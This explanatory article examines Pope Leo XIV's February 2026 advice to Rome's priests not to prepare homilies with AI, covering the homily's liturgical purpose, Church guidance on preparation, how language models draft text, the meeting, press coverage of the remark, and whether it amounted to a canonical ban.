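# Pope Leo XIV's advice to Rome's priests not to write homilies with AI (February 2026)

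## What a homily is and who decides how it is prepared

A homily is the preaching that a priest, deacon or bishop gives after the Gospel reading at Mass, the central act of Catholic worship. "Sermon" is a broader term for any Christian preaching. On 19 February 2026 Pope Leo XIV, the head of the Catholic Church, urged the priests of the Diocese of Rome not to prepare their homilies with artificial intelligence (AI). Clergy of several faiths had already tried using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help with preaching. How good the pope's advice is depends partly on what a homily is for, which Catholic authorities had written about in some detail years before such systems existed.

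### The homily's place in the Mass

The Mass has two main parts. In the Liturgy of the Word, the people listen to readings from the Bible. In the Liturgy of the Eucharist, the priest consecrates bread and wine, which Catholics believe become the body and blood of Christ, and the people receive communion. *The Structure of the Mass, Its Elements, and Its Parts*, from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), reproduces the Church's rules for the order of the rite. On most Sundays, a reader begins with a passage from the Old Testament. A psalm follows, then a passage from one of the New Testament letters. Everyone stands while a deacon or priest reads from one of the four Gospels. The people then sit for the homily. After a short silence, they stand again to recite the Creed, a fixed summary of Catholic belief, and to pray for the Church and the world.

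The readings come from the Lectionary, a book that assigns passages to each day of the Church's year, so the preacher does not choose them. The Lectionary spreads the Sunday readings over a three-year cycle. On a given Sunday, priests in very different parishes therefore mostly preach on the same few paragraphs of Scripture.

Canon 767 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* reserves the homily to a priest or deacon. It requires a homily at every Mass with a congregation on Sundays and holy days of obligation, the feasts when Catholics must attend Mass, unless there is a grave cause to omit it. On weekdays the Church only recommends one, most strongly in Advent and Lent, the seasons before Christmas and Easter. A parish priest therefore has to prepare a homily at least once a week, even if he has no talent for preaching.

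Under canon 766, lay people may sometimes preach in a church, but they may not give the homily. The *Homiletic Directory* (2014), a handbook from what was then the Vatican's Congregation for Divine Worship and the Discipline of the Sacraments, accepts that well-trained lay people can instruct and move an audience. But it argues that the homily is itself an act of worship, and so belongs to those whom the Church ordains to lead worship. Canon 767 specifies who may give the homily but does not mention who writes it.

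### What a homily is for

This view of the homily as worship took its present form in the twentieth century. A specialist in Catholic liturgy wrote in The Conversation in 2023 that bishops did most of the preaching in the early Church, and that medieval priests could preach too but their chief duty was to say Mass. The well-known Franciscan and Dominican preachers, the specialist added, did much of their work in streets and town squares. According to the Congregation for Divine Worship, when there was a sermon at Mass, it was for many centuries often a moral or doctrinal lesson with no necessary connection to the rest of the Mass.

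The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops from 1962 to 1965, changed the emphasis in preaching. In *Sacrosanctum Concilium* (1963), the Council's document on worship, the bishops called the homily part of the liturgy itself. They wanted preachers to draw mainly on Scripture and the texts of the Mass, and to proclaim what God has done and, in the Catholic understanding, is still doing in the celebration.

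The 2014 handbook turns this into practical advice. It begins by distinguishing a homily from a talk on a topic unrelated to the day's readings, a detailed study of a biblical text, a class in doctrine and a session of personal testimony. A homily may include elements of all four, but none should dominate it.

The Congregation for Divine Worship proposed that the preacher first explain the day's readings and prayers in the light of the Paschal Mystery, the Catholic term for Christ's death and resurrection. He would then lead his listeners towards the Eucharist they are about to celebrate, and could close, more briefly, with how they might carry this into their daily lives.

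The advice on personal testimony matters for any argument about AI because it allows a homily to go well beyond what the preacher has lived through but still requires him to believe it. Christians call such testimony "witness", meaning that a person makes faith known by speaking and living from their own experience of it. The Congregation for Divine Worship wanted the homily to convey what the whole Church believes, not just one man's account of his own life. It added that a preacher may hold up a standard of holiness he has not reached, since he preaches Christ and not himself. But it also wanted him to speak so that people can sense his belief in the power of God.

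Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, put more weight on the personal side. *Evangelii Gaudium*, his long 2013 letter on preaching the Gospel, gave twenty-five paragraphs to the homily and its preparation. He described the homily as a moment in a conversation between God and his people, with the preacher as go-between, and compared the right tone to that of a mother talking to her child. He also treated it as a test of how close a pastor is to his parishioners. He wrote that lay people suffer from having to listen to homilies and the clergy from having to preach them. He wanted homilies to be short, because a preacher who can hold a crowd for an hour makes his own words more important than the celebration.

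### The preparation the Church asks for

*Evangelii Gaudium* sets out a method for preparing a homily, and the Congregation for Divine Worship adopted and expanded it a year later. Much of the method follows *lectio divina* (Latin for "divine reading"), an old monastic way of praying with the Bible that moves from reading to meditation, then prayer, then contemplation.

The priest begins by asking for the help of the Holy Spirit, then gives the biblical text his whole attention. Francis warned that reading for quick and easy results is useless. The priest needs to work out what the words meant when they were written, two or three thousand years ago. Francis recommended noticing which words recur, how the passage is built and what part each character plays. The aim is to find the main message and the effect its author wanted. For example, Francis said that a passage written to console people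 should not be used to correct their errors. At this stage, the Congregation for Divine Worship recommended that priests consult commentaries and dictionaries, and suggested that they ask why the Lectionary starts and stops the passage where it does.

Next the priest applies the text to himself. Francis suggested questions for him to ask, including what troubles him in the passage and what he might need to change in his life because of it. Francis noted that people often avoid such questions by immediately thinking about what the text means for others. He called a preacher who never lets the text touch his own life, and never takes time to pray with it, "a false prophet, a fraud, a shallow impostor". In this stage, called meditation, the priest also considers the Church's wider tradition and the circumstances of the people who will be at Mass on Sunday. The Congregation for Divine Worship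 called meditation the heart of the preparation. The priest then prays in reply to the text, and after that turns to contemplation, trying to see the world as God sees it and asking what change of heart God wants from him.

Francis says that a preacher must study his people as well as the text, and learn their language, their way of life and the questions they ask, since there is no point in answering questions that nobody has. The handbook recommends starting several days ahead, so that the preacher has time to include events in the parish and in society.

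The priest writes the homily only after that. Francis wanted homilies to have a single theme, a clear order, a hopeful tone, and plain words instead of seminary vocabulary. He passed on an old teacher's advice that a good homily has an idea, a sentiment and an image.

All this takes time, and many priests have little of it. Francis knew that but still asked them to set aside enough time every week, even if other important work had to suffer. He called a preacher who does not prepare "dishonest and irresponsible" with his gifts.

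The method still allows a priest to use aids and work with others. The Congregation for Divine Worship recommended scholarly works and published reflections on the Sunday readings, and at the back of its handbook it printed a table matching each Sunday's readings to passages in the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of doctrine. It also sketched approaches to particular Sundays but said these were not sample homilies. Francis liked the idea of priests, deacons and lay people meeting to find ways to improve preaching. Help with research and ideas thus had official approval well before chatbots could provide it. The meditation is harder to delegate because its purpose is to change the man who does it.

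In practice, each priest decides how to prepare his Sunday homily, within whatever rules his bishop has made. *Evangelii Gaudium* is an exhortation, a form of papal teaching that urges and advises, and Francis spoke of offering suggestions. The handbook's advice is deliberately general because preachers and parishes differ so much.

### The pope as bishop of Rome

A bishop oversees all the preaching in his diocese, the territory in his care. Under canon 772 of the Code of Canon Law, preachers must follow the norms he issues. In Catholic theology, a parish priest also stands in for his bishop when he preaches. The bishops at the Second Vatican Council reasoned that a bishop cannot be in every church at once, so he has to set up parishes, each under a pastor who takes his place.

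The pope is the bishop of Rome as well as the leader of about 1.4 billion Catholics. Francis (2023), in *In Ecclesiarum Communione*, a law on the government of the diocese, called providing for the Church of Rome a primary concern of its bishop. Leo XIV met Rome's priests in February as their local bishop. In *Audience with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, Leo XIV (2026) talked about what it takes to serve as Bishop of Rome in a city that seemed to him changed each time he came back. He recalled that as a diocesan bishop he used to meet his priests every month, and regretted that he could not see those of Rome more often.

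The pope seldom sees Rome's priests because someone else runs the diocese. A cardinal vicar general handles its ordinary business in his name, with a deputy and several auxiliary bishops (Brockhaus, *Pope Leo XIV continues reform of Diocese of Rome*, 2026). In February 2026 the vicar was Cardinal Baldo Reina, who introduced the priests' questions to the pope. Even major pastoral initiatives usually come from the vicar's office (Crux, *Pope reforms Rome's vicariate, Holy See's financial oversight outfit*, 2026).

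Francis's 2023 law shifted power from the vicar to the pope. *Pope Francis reorganizes Vicariate of Rome to be more collegial* (2023), in the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano, quotes the rule that the vicar must report to the pope before starting anything important or unusual. That rule was in force when Leo met the priests, but on 30 June 2026 he amended the law and gave significant powers back to the vicar. Brockhaus reports that the diocese's council of bishops, over which the pope had formally presided, became an advisory body under the vicar. Priests in Rome deal with the vicar for most purposes, so a morning of direct advice from the pope is unusual for them.

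### How a language model produces a homily

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request. Its developers first train it on an enormous quantity of writing. The program repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers to make the right continuation more probable. Developers then train it further to give useful answers and follow instructions. If a priest asks for an eight-minute homily on the parable of the prodigal son, the model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, selects one, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the step more than a thousand times until the homily is complete. Many current systems also write out a plan first or look up the day's readings online, but they still compose the homily one piece at a time.

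The result reads smoothly because the model was trained on a vast number of sermons, commentaries and Bible translations, and has learned their usual patterns. It tends to be sound in doctrine for a similar reason. Catholic writers broadly agree that the father in the parable stands for God and the son for the repentant sinner, so the most likely continuation is usually also the orthodox one. A priest can make errors less likely by pasting in the relevant part of the Catechism, but mistakes still happen and he has to check the text. No step in the process requires anyone to believe that God forgives sinners. A well-read atheist could similarly write an acceptable homily from knowledge of what Christians say. The model also has no information about the parish beyond what the priest types in or what it can find online.

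A homily is AI-drafted when an AI model produces most of the text, even if the priest edits it afterwards. It is AI-assisted when the priest composes it himself and uses the model to look something up, criticise a draft or translate a paragraph.

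## What the pope told Rome's priests on 19 February 2026

Leo met the priests of Rome in the Paul VI Hall, the Vatican's main indoor audience hall. The meeting took place the day after Ash Wednesday, the start of Lent, according to Rome Reports' *What is the urgent priority for today?* (2026). Hundreds of priests attended, and it was his first Lenten meeting with them, according to Exaudi's *Pope Leo XIV exhorts the clergy of Rome* (2026). Catholics treat Lent as a season of penance, and Leo joked that for him, at least, the meeting was no penance but a great joy. He did not mention AI in his prepared address, only in the questions that followed.

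### The address on rekindling a gift

Leo XIV built the address on a New Testament line in which the apostle Paul tells his younger colleague Timothy to rekindle the gift of God within him. Leo read the line as advice to a community that had lost some of its early freshness, and applied it to the diocese. He compared the Holy Spirit and the tradition that the Church of Rome has received to a fire whose embers still burn under ash. He said that tiredness, routine and discouragement at the decline in religious practice have weakened the fire, and that it needs to be revived.

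He applied this first to ordinary parish work. Parishes, he said, still organise themselves mainly around providing the sacraments, the Church's central rites such as baptism and communion. That model assumes families and society will pass on the faith without much help. Leo thinks they no longer do, so he told the priests that proclaiming the Gospel had to come first again. He quoted Paul's question about how people are to hear of Christ without a preacher. He had made a similar point three weeks earlier in a letter to the priests of Madrid, printed in the Holy See's official gazette, *Acta Apostolicae Sedis* (2026). Christians and their neighbours no longer share a moral vocabulary, he wrote, so a priest cannot assume people have already heard the basic message.

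Leo also asked neighbouring parishes to plan together instead of duplicating each other's work. He asked all the priests to stay close to young people, many of whom live without any reference to God. He had no easy solutions for this, but suggested listening and being present. He ended by urging the younger priests to talk to others about their tiredness and crises.

Two points in the address relate to what Leo said later about AI, though he did not connect either with technology himself. If the surrounding culture no longer teaches people the faith, more depends on what they hear from the priest on Sunday. Near the start, Leo also told the priests that they were not "passive executors" of a pastoral plan that others had drawn up, but should bring their own creativity and gifts to the work.

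### Four questions behind closed doors

Cardinal Reina, the vicar, then introduced the dialogue. He said many priests would have liked to ask something, so the organisers had sorted the questions by age group and chosen one priest to speak for each group. Fr Francesco Melone, whom Leo had ordained the previous May, spoke for the youngest. Fr Giacomo Pavanello, who runs a parish of about 40,000 inhabitants in the Magliana district, asked about current pastoral challenges. Fr Romano De Angelis, a hospital chaplain who had been a priest for 39 years, asked about friendship and jealousy among priests. Fr Tonino Panfili, a year older than the pope, spoke for the elderly.

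Francis (2018) used a similar format in *Incontro con i parroci di Roma*, answering questions, also arranged by age, that a group of Rome's priests had prepared. The Vatican published a transcript of his answers.

The 2026 dialogue took place behind closed doors, and the Vatican released its contents the next day, Friday 20 February, Cernuzio reported in *Pope in dialogue with Rome's priests* for Vatican News, the Holy See's news service. Mancini (2026), in *Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies*, described the exchange as private and off camera. The Holy See Press Office's Italian bulletin notice of 19 February, *Incontro con il Clero della Diocesi di Roma* (2026), introduces only the address. Martínez-Bordiú (2026) also covered only the address in *Pope Leo encourages young priests in crisis to share their fatigue* for EWTN News, a Catholic news agency.

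The meeting was closed to the press, but some journalists pieced together the dialogue from people who had been there. The official English bulletin now carries the address and the whole dialogue, including the questions, under the date of the meeting. The Vatican website's list of the pope's speeches, the Holy See's *Speeches 2026 February* (2026), offers the meeting in seven languages, and the official gazette printed the Italian text on 6 March.

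The Italian text is the better source when the exact words matter. Leo spoke without a script in Italian, which is not his first language. Some of his sentences change direction halfway, so the translators had to decide what he meant. The English version also repeats a long passage of the third answer by mistake.

Melone opened by asking how young priests could be credible adults for teenagers without turning evangelisation into entertainment. He said a relationship with God grows in private prayer and does not depend on big crowds or charismatic leaders. Leo replied that a young priest should be close to young people but not just one of them, and that he can offer them witness through the example of a life filled by friendship with Jesus.

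### The aside on artificial intelligence

Pavanello asked the second question, and the pope made his remark on AI in his answer. Pavanello said religion was moving to the margins of society, above all in big cities like Rome, and asked how priests could influence this culture without going back to methods from the past. He said the Gospel had always gone through inculturation, which means being expressed in the language and life of a particular community, but that priests now probably faced a new round of it. He asked how they could help the process and not hinder it.

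Leo XIV began with the need for priests to know the people they serve. "If you want to love someone, you must first get to know them," he said. He noted that over the three periods he had lived in Rome, the streets and potholes had stayed the same but life had changed. A priest who moves to a new parish therefore cannot simply repeat what worked in the last one.

His example was a visit the previous Sunday to a parish in Ostia, Rome's coastal district. He had thought hard beforehand about how to speak to the people there. In that day's Gospel, Jesus extends the commandment against killing to cover anger and insults. In his homily, which the Holy See's gazette prints, Leo connected this with the violence in Ostia, some of it among teenagers and fed by drugs, some of it by criminal gangs. He also recalled that Pope Benedict XV had dedicated the parish to Mary, Queen of Peace, in the middle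 of the First World War. Few of the other priests in Rome who had the same Gospel passage that Sunday could have used these examples.

Leo then turned to artificial intelligence and the internet, which he had not yet mentioned. He said they are part of a priest's life too and arrive "even if we do not want it". "Incidentally," he went on, "I invite you to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence!" The Italian for "incidentally" is *tra parentesi*, literally "in parentheses", and "I invite you" is *faccio l'invito*, literally "I make the invitation". The invitation and the two reasons for it take up three sentences, fewer than ninety words in English.

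Taken literally, Leo's phrase about preparing homilies "with" AI covers homilies written with AI's help as well as those AI drafts. He did not distinguish between the two or give an example, but both of his reasons apply most clearly to priests who let AI write the homily.

Leo's first reason was that the brain, like a muscle, needs use. Muscles die if we do not move them, he said, and "our intelligence, your intelligence" also needs some exercise if we are not to lose the ability. His warning is milder than the comparison suggests, because the priest risks losing a skill and Leo prescribed only "a little" exercise. He cited no research and did not say how much use of AI would do harm.

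He immediately added, "But it takes much more than that". He said that a true homily means sharing the faith, and that AI "will never be able to share the faith". The Italian, *mai arriverà a poter condividere la fede*, is closer to "will never get to the point of being able to share the faith", which makes it plainer that he meant future systems as well as present ones. He said the most important part was that parishioners want to see their priest's own faith and his experience of having known and loved Jesus Christ.

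Leo thus ranked his two reasons, and the order matters in practice. A priest who left his homilies to a chatbot could still keep his mind fit by teaching a class or writing a book. Doing so would largely address the first reason but not the second at all.

The end of the passage also links the remark about AI to Pavanello's question. Leo spoke of offering a service that is "inculturated" in the parish where the priest works, repeating Pavanello's word. He placed the remark between advice to study the local community and advice to let people see one's faith, and a priest who leaves the whole job to a machine can skip both. Leo did not explicitly say, however, that a language model does not know the parish.

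The transcript doesn't convey Leo's tone, but L'Unione Sarda's *The Pope to Roman priests*, a Sardinian newspaper account based on people at the meeting, describes him as speaking "jokingly but not entirely". The priest who described the meeting to Mancini remembered Leo adding that he now sees and hears of priests preparing homilies with AI. The published text doesn't include that remark or anything else about how common the practice is, so the priest may have been giving his own interpretation of the word "temptation".

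### Prayer, followers and likes

Leo went straight from AI to prayer, which he called part of the answer to all the questions. He contrasted rushing through the breviary, the book of psalms and readings that priests pray each day, with spending time with God, listening to the psalms and the rest of Scripture, and speaking honestly about one's difficulties. He suggested asking, "Why, Lord, what do you want from me?" This is close to the meditation and prayer that the Vatican's 2014 handbook for preachers puts at the centre of preparing a homily.

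He mentioned in passing that he also has the breviary on his mobile phone, and he evidently had no objection to a priest praying from a screen. It bothered him when a priest hurried through the whole text without paying attention to it. The priest who spoke to Mancini called the part of the answer on prayer a "strong recommendation."

A priest with such a life, Leo continued, can offer people "something that is not ours". His next sentence is hard to follow in either language. In the official English it begins, "It is not because I am that I offer what I am", and he goes on to call this "often a deception on the internet, on TikTok". He then imitated a priest who boasts of his many followers and likes and takes them as proof that people value what he says. "It is not you," Leo answered. Using "we" throughout, he said that if priests are not passing on the message of Jesus Christ, perhaps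 they are mistaken, and they need to think humbly about who they are and what they are doing.

The pope most likely meant that a priest is not there to offer his own personality, and that social media makes this easy to forget. An app counts reactions to the priest on the screen but cannot measure whether anyone came closer to Christ, so a priest who relies on those counts can score well and still fail at his job.

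Cernuzio's English report for Vatican News gives the line a slightly different sense, using "illusion" where the official translation has "deception". The Italian is *inganno*, which covers both fooling someone and being fooled. "Illusion" places the mistake only in the priest's mind, while "deception" leaves open that his followers are misled too, or that the medium misleads them all. The choice was probably not an attempt to soften the pope's words, because the heading over the same passage is "The deceptions of the internet". The report also smooths out the grammar, so that the illusion lies in *thinking* one is offering oneself. In the Italian, the deception is more naturally the offering of oneself.

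Leo's warning that "It is not you" seems to conflict with what he had told the priests about AI a minute earlier, that people want to see "your faith, your experience". His letter to the priests of Madrid, in the same issue of the Holy See's gazette, helps to reconcile the two. He told them that they were not the source but the channel, and that they also needed to drink the water they carried. A priest does not live to put himself on show, he wrote, but nor does he live to hide. In other words, the faith has to be the priest's own, though its content comes from elsewhere.

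Leo's objection to an AI-drafted homily has to be that its words don't come from someone who has taken the message to heart. He cannot object simply because its ideas are borrowed, since on his account the message of every good homily is borrowed. The priest chasing followers has a different problem, because people can see him but he has put himself in the place of the message.

He was also not telling priests to leave the internet. In July 2025 he had welcomed Catholic influencers to St Peter's Basilica and told them that the Church's mission is to announce peace to the world, a peace that comes from God (Leo XIV, 2025, *Saluto del Santo Padre Leone XIV agli influencer e missionari digitali*).

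### Study and screens

In response to De Angelis's question about jealousy, Leo recalled a priest who once told him that he had not opened a book since leaving the seminary. "My goodness, I thought, how sad!" Leo said, and how sad for the man's parishioners, "who have to listen to God knows what". He told the priests that study has to continue throughout their lives.

That priest preached without a chatbot's help, so Leo knew that a homily written without AI can be poor. He did not claim that giving up AI would be enough to make it good. He recommended reading, preferably with others. He described a group of priests in Chicago who had agreed at their ordination to meet every month. When he got to know them, one member was 93 and the survivors were still meeting. They prayed together, and each month they discussed an article that one of them had chosen and sent round beforehand. Leo did not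 say whether priests could use a language model in this kind of study, for example to explain a difficult article.

Apart from his remarks on AI and TikTok, Leo mentioned screens in three of his four answers, usually as a poor substitute for company. He told Melone that many young people live alone with their smartphones and mistake what is on them for friendship. He told De Angelis that priests should meet in person and "not via a screen", though he allowed that online meetings have some value. In his reply to Panfili, he praised lay people who take communion to the sick, but said this did not entitle the priest to stay at home looking at the internet while they did the visiting.

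He also told Panfili that elderly and bedridden priests can still do a great service by praying for others. But that takes practice as well, and a man who has not prayed for forty years will find it hard to start when he is sick in bed.

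## How the remark was reported, and whether it was a ban

By 1 March, ten days after the meeting, news sites in Ireland, Canada, Kenya, Pakistan and the Philippines had run separate stories on the pope's aside about AI. Editors generally agreed that he did not want priests to prepare homilies with AI, but their descriptions of the remark ranged from asking to forbidding. The difference matters because a priest can weigh advice against his own circumstances and sometimes decline it, while a valid ban would bind him even if he thought the pope's reasons were poor.

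### How the news spread

The first accounts came from people who had been in the hall, and they differed on what Leo said. The priest who spoke to ACI Stampa, the Italian sister service of EWTN News, remembered that the pope had "invited" them, and Mancini kept that verb in the report of 20 February. L'Unione Sarda, which also relied on people at the meeting, turned the invitation into a command: "Resist and don't use artificial intelligence for homilies." It also made Leo's first reason more drastic, saying in both the article and the headline that the brain itself dies, whereas in the transcript unused muscles die and an unexercised intelligence loses an ability.

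Vatican News reported the dialogue on 20 February, the day of its release, and almost everyone else relied mainly on that report, as their shared wording shows. In the official English translation, Leo XIV talks of exercising the intelligence so as not to lose "this ability". Vatican News had "this capacity", and so did National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo tells priests not to use AI to write homilies*, The Journal's *Pope asks priests to use their brains not AI to prepare homilies* in Ireland, NDTV's *'Resist The Temptation'* in India and CTV News in Canada. Their quotations also omit "your intelligence" from Leo's phrase "our intelligence, your intelligence", in which he turned from people in general to the priests in front of him.

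Some outlets gave the AI remark more prominence than others. On 21 February, the American Catholic agency OSV News put AI and TikTok at the top of its report, *Pope Leo XIV tells priests not to use AI to write homilies* (2026). Catholic Connect's *Pope Leo XIV in Dialogue with Rome's Priests* (2026), dated 22 February, has a headline about friendship, envy and the internet, and mentions AI only in the text.

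The Spanish magazine Omnes published the agency's story on its site on 23 February as *Pope urges not to use AI for homilies* (Mares, 2026). The English text seems to have been translated into Spanish and back, because in it the pope asks priests not to use AI to write "his homilies". The Spanish *sus homilías* can mean either "his homilies" or "their homilies".

Much of the general press reported the remark about a week after the meeting. On 26 February, the entertainment site Dexerto published *Pope Leo XIV warns priests against using AI to write sermons* (Busby, 2026), and Colombia One published *Pope Leo XIV Warns Priests Against Using AI to Write Sermons* (Moeed, 2026). The Express Tribune (2026) in Pakistan reported it on 27 February, as did Citizen Digital in Kenya, in *'The brain needs to be used', Pope Leo warns priests* (Kimani, 2026), and the celebrity magazine Hola, in *Pope Leo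 XIV tells priests to stop using AI for sermons* (Loreto, 2026). PhilSTAR Life published *Pope Leo XIV asks priests not to use AI when writing homilies* (2026) on 28 February, and CP24 published *Pope Leo XIV tells priests to avoid AI for sermon writing* (2026) on 1 March.

These articles show little sign of new reporting. The Express Tribune's opening sentence is almost the same as Busby's from the day before, and CP24 and CTV News share a misprint, "Like a all the muscles". The copying also lost Leo's tone. L'Unione Sarda had noted that he was speaking half in jest, but the longer articles in The Journal, NDTV, CTV News and Colombia One leave that out, and their readers would have assumed he was entirely serious.

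### The verbs in the headlines

Only one of the headlines compared below uses Leo's own verb, "invite", and it appears there in a quotation from a priest who was at the meeting. Of the verbs editors chose themselves, "asks" is the closest. "Tells" is harder to judge because it can introduce advice, as when a doctor tells a patient to exercise more, or an order, as when an officer tells a soldier to halt. "Warns" emphasizes the danger without specifying what authority the speaker is using.

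Only one of about thirty English-language headlines from February to April 2026 presented the remark as a ban. It was *Pope Forbids Priests from Using Artificial Intelligence for Sermon Preparation*, published by UNN, a news agency in Kyiv. The article does not support its headline. The summary uses "urged", the first sentence uses "demanded", and further down the pope "called on" priests and "warned" them.

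Another Ukrainian outlet, 112.ua, used a more cautious headline, *Pope Leo XIV Warns Clergy Against Using AI to Write Homilies*, but called the remark a "directive" in the text. The article's web address preserves a Ukrainian headline in which the pope warns priests why sermons *ne mozhna* be written with AI. The phrase can mean "must not" or "cannot", so a Ukrainian reader could have taken it as a prohibition or as a remark about what AI can do.

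Several of these outlets are Italian, Spanish or Ukrainian, but the count covers only their pages in English. It does not show how often editors used the words for "bans" or "forbids" in Italian (*vieta*), Spanish (*prohíbe*), Portuguese (*proíbe*), French (*interdit*) or German (*verbietet*).

Some headlines were more colourful. Wilkins's *Pope Implores Priests to Stop Writing Sermons Using ChatGPT*, on the technology site Futurism, and GMX's *Pope Leo XIV implores Catholic priests not to use AI* both used the verb "implores". On 26 February, NewMaxx (2026), in *Pope Leo's on the warpath about AI again*, posted a link under a headline that described him as "telling off priests". At the other extreme, Digital Watch's headline, *Pope Leo XIV calls for responsible AI use in homilies*, left out the advice against AI. The table is ordered roughly from the weakest wording to the strongest.

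| Outlet or writer | Date in 2026 | Wording of the headline | Compared with "I invite you to resist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch | Undated | Calls for responsible use | Weaker, and suggests that some use is fine |
| The Journal | After 22 February | Asks | About the same |
| PhilSTAR Life | 28 February | Asks | About the same |
| Mares, Omnes | 23 February | Urges | Slightly stronger |
| GMX | March | Implores | More emotional, but still no command |
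| Wilkins, Futurism | Late February | Implores to stop | More emotional, and assumes priests already do it |
| Kimani, Citizen Digital | 27 February | Warns | Stresses danger |
| Moeed, Colombia One | 26 February | Warns | Stresses danger |
| CP24 | 1 March | Tells to avoid | Stronger, possibly an instruction |
| OSV News | 21 February | Tells not to | Stronger, possibly an instruction |
| Mancini, EWTN News | 20 February | Tells | Stronger, possibly an instruction |
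| Loreto, Hola | 27 February | Tells to stop | Stronger, and assumes priests already do it |
| L'Unione Sarda | Undated | "Don't use" | A command, in quotation marks |
| NewMaxx | 26 February | Telling off | A rebuke for something already done |
| UNN | Undated | Forbids | A ban |

The wording did not grow steadily stronger as the story spread. Mancini's headline used "tells" the day after the meeting, and PhilSTAR Life used "asks" eight days later. Most editors left out the invitation from the start, probably because it makes a dull headline.

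The articles were often milder than their headlines. Loreto's text describes the pope as "advising" priests against relying too much on AI, CP24's uses "advised against", and National Catholic Reporter's uses "urged". PhilSTAR Life's headline was milder than its article, with "asks" in the headline and "told" in the first sentence. People who read only the headlines would mostly have thought Leo's remark was firmer than it was.

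### Words the pope did not use

Some journalists also attributed to Leo words that are not in the transcript. The easiest example to trace is "Use your brains more". The priest who talked to ACI Stampa said that the pope had "invited us to use our brains more". The headline NewMaxx passed on kept "us" and "our", so a careful reader could tell that a priest was speaking. In March, GMX changed "our" to "your" and printed the phrase as the pope's own. Leo had said that the brain needs to be used and that intelligence needs a little exercise. The priest summarized this fairly, but his phrase is ruder when quoted as Leo's, because "more" implies that the priests in the hall had not been using their brains enough.

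Moeed's article in Colombia One begins with a sentence in quotation marks that Leo never spoke, "Do not rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to write sermons". A later passage is more misleading. The Vatican had recently introduced a system that translates liturgical texts into as many as 60 languages. Moeed wrote that the pope "drew a firm line" between technology as a tool and technology that shapes spiritual teaching, and that the pope suggested translation services could help people understand the Church's message. Leo drew no such line and did not mention translation in the dialogue. His remark leaves open what he thinks of a priest who writes his own homily and has a language model translate or criticise it, though the article gives the impression that he had settled the matter.

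NDTV quoted the pope as saying, "Seeking illusion on the internet, on TikTok, can't replace an authentic spiritual connection," but the transcript does not contain this sentence. His actual sentence about TikTok is hard to follow, and someone may have tried to tidy it up. CTV News reported that he encouraged priests to use social media to spread the Gospel. In the dialogue he criticised priests who measure themselves by followers and likes, but did not recommend preaching online.

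Wilkins, Busby, The Express Tribune and International Business Times UK's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Priests Against ChatGPT Sermons and TikTok Fame* all mentioned ChatGPT, though Leo named no product. This matters less than an invented quotation, since ChatGPT is the chatbot most readers know, but a priest who uses a different one could think the pope didn't mean him.

Digital Watch changed the advice itself, saying in its summary that Leo called for "responsible and discerning use of AI in religious ministry" and warned against over-reliance. Gajitos's Gulf News article, *AI cannot share faith*, likewise presented the remark as a message about responsible use of technology. A priest who has a model draft his homily and then carefully checks the doctrine might well consider that responsible use, but Leo's advice, taken literally, was not to do this.

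The softer version may come from Vatican News. PhilSTAR Life and UNN both cite it and report that Leo asked priests to be vigilant about AI and the internet. The word "vigilant" is not in the transcript, and it could easily have been reworded as advice to use AI responsibly.

The worst errors are on websites that do little or no reporting. The AI Update attributed the remark to Pope Francis, who had died in April 2025. It copied Mancini's headline word for word, above an article that reads as if a language model had written it. The article does not quote the pope, and it uses "counsel", "papal directive" and "exhortation" interchangeably to describe the remark. AI Watch reported a "clear and firm directive" to clergy and theologians, and put "brains and hearts" in quotation marks, though Leo did not use that phrase.

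### What a ban would require

In the Catholic Church, an authority can forbid something by making a law or by giving a formal command to particular people. Under canon 7 of the Code of Canon Law, a law comes into existence when the legislator promulgates it, meaning officially publishes it as law. Under canon 8, popes normally promulgate laws for the whole Church in the Holy See's gazette, the *Acta Apostolicae Sedis*, and these take effect three months after the date of the issue. A bishop decides how to promulgate a law he makes for his own diocese, and it normally takes effect after one month.

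Canon 49 defines a singular precept as a decree that directly and lawfully orders one or more specific people to do something or refrain from it. The authority must issue the decree in writing and notify the people concerned in the proper form before enforcing it. Canon 1371 provides for the punishment of anyone who disobeys a lawful command and persists after a warning.

Leo's dialogue appeared in the same gazette, but that alone did not make it a law. The gazette also prints homilies, letters and speeches, and a text printed there can be a law only if it lays down a rule.

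Pope Francis's constitution on the diocese of Lüliang in China, signed in October 2024 and printed in Acta Apostolicae Sedis (2025) the following February, contains both a wish and a binding declaration. Near the end, Francis uses the Latin verb *optamus* ("we wish") to express his hope that the diocese's Catholics will show renewed love for the Church. He then declares the constitution valid now and in the future, despite any rules to the contrary. The diocese could not ignore the changes to its legal position, but a Catholic there who felt no renewed love would break no law. Leo's invitation to the priests of Rome resembles the wish, and nothing in the dialogue resembles the declaration.

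Leo's remark reads as advice, though it could be argued that he gave an oral command, since he had the authority and was speaking to a definite group. He gave the priests no document, introduced the remark with "incidentally", and used the verb "invite", which does not order anyone to do anything. He used the same verb elsewhere that morning. In the address he invited the younger priests never to close themselves off, and in his last answer he invited everyone present to think of elderly or sick people they could call or visit, which nobody would treat as a papal command.

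The priests had also asked for advice. Melone asked what Leo "would advise" young clergy, De Angelis asked for "your advice and some suggestions", and Panfili asked what he would suggest to priests who are alone and ill. Leo replied, among other things, that priests should not be afraid to knock on a colleague's door, and that the parish priest with the best cook might invite the others to lunch.

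The remark would also be too vague to apply as a rule. Preparing a homily "with artificial intelligence" could cover asking a chatbot for the whole text, translating a German commentary by machine, or using a search engine that puts an AI summary above its results. A ban would need to specify which of these it forbids, while advice can leave that to the priests' judgment.

The remark was therefore an exhortation and created no legal duty. A priest in Rome who preached an AI-drafted homily the following Sunday would have gone against his bishop's advice but would not have broken a law.

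Leo could have made a rule, either for Rome, under the bishop's power over preaching in canon 772, or for the whole Church. Other bishops could make rules for their own dioceses, such as forbidding priests to deliver AI-drafted homilies or requiring them to tell the congregation when they deliver one.

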